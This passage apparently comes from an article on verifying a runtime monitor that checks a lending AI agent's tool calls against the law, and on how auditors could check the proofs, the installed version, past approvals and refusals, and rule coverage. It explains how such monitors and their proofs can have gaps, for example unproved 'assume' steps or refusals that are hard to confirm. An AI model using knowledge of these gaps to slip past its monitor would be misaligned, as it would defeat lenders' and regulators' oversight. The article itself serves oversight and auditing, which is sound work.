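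However, the monitor around an agent is, like the metro software, an ordinary program with a fixed task, and its owner controls each version. A regulator could reasonably give it the kind of credit that DO-333 gives aircraft software. The lender would then prove the monitor's logic instead of unit testing it. It would still test the installed monitor with the real tools and databases, and evaluate the whole agent. Without a provision like DO-333 in the AI standards, the lender can't count on that credit.

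### What an auditor could check

Bank regulators have long supervised models about which little can be proved. In 2011, the US Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency issued guidance that shaped how American banks validate their models. It called for people other than a model's developers to examine its theory and data, monitor its use and compare its predictions with outcomes. Banks were expected to validate purchased models too, even if the vendor kept some details secret. A lender that rents a language model is in the same position. A proof about the monitor could help reviewers examine the design, but comparing predictions with outcomes would still require data on which borrowers repaid.

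Outside audits may also become more common. Illinois's SB 315, for example, provides for annual audits from 2028. An auditor who receives a machine-readable proof can check it with a program in minutes or hours. Ideally, the auditor runs the program on a separate computer and first confirms that it rejects a false statement.

Next, the auditor needs to find out what the proof assumes. Dafny, the language SOTERIA uses, has an `assume` statement, which the verifier accepts without proof. An engineer might add one to get past a difficult step and forget to remove it. Lean can list every axiom a theorem depends on. The auditor also needs the lender's tests of outside data, such as credit scores.

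Some proofs exist only on paper and cover an algorithm rather than the code that implements it. The auditor then has to check that the code matches the algorithm, or have an engineer do so. To confirm that the lender is running the proved version, the auditor can rebuild the monitor from the source code that the proof covers and compare the result with the installed copy. This works only if the same source code always produces an identical program, which engineers have to arrange in advance.

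Past decisions are easier to check than the monitor's general logic. When Z3 approves a call, it has found a permitted continuation of the run. If the lender records that continuation, a short program can confirm that it satisfies the rules, so the auditor doesn't have to trust Z3. A refusal is harder to confirm because Z3 has to show that no permitted continuation exists. An auditor looking for illegal approvals can concentrate on the calls Z3 approved, but one investigating complaints from rejected applicants also needs to check the refusals.

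Deciding whether the rules match the law takes legal knowledge. An auditor could choose 20 clauses from the lending laws and ask to see the formula for each. If a clause has no formula, the lender should be able to explain what other evidence it has. The auditor can also submit a few clearly illegal cases to the monitor.

Software can take over some routine audit work. Paul and Nandy turned parts of the AI Act into 43 checks that run before and during a system's use. Where the law doesn't specify a level, as with "appropriate" robustness, the company must declare and justify a number, so an auditor can see and dispute the choice. In tests on two company systems, the checks reproduced every finding of a manual expert audit and cut labor by about 75%.

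Two systems are a small sample, and matching one manual audit doesn't show that the audit found every problem. Some checks also establish only that a document, such as the training data summary that a model's provider must publish, exists in machine-readable form. A person still has to judge the summary's quality.
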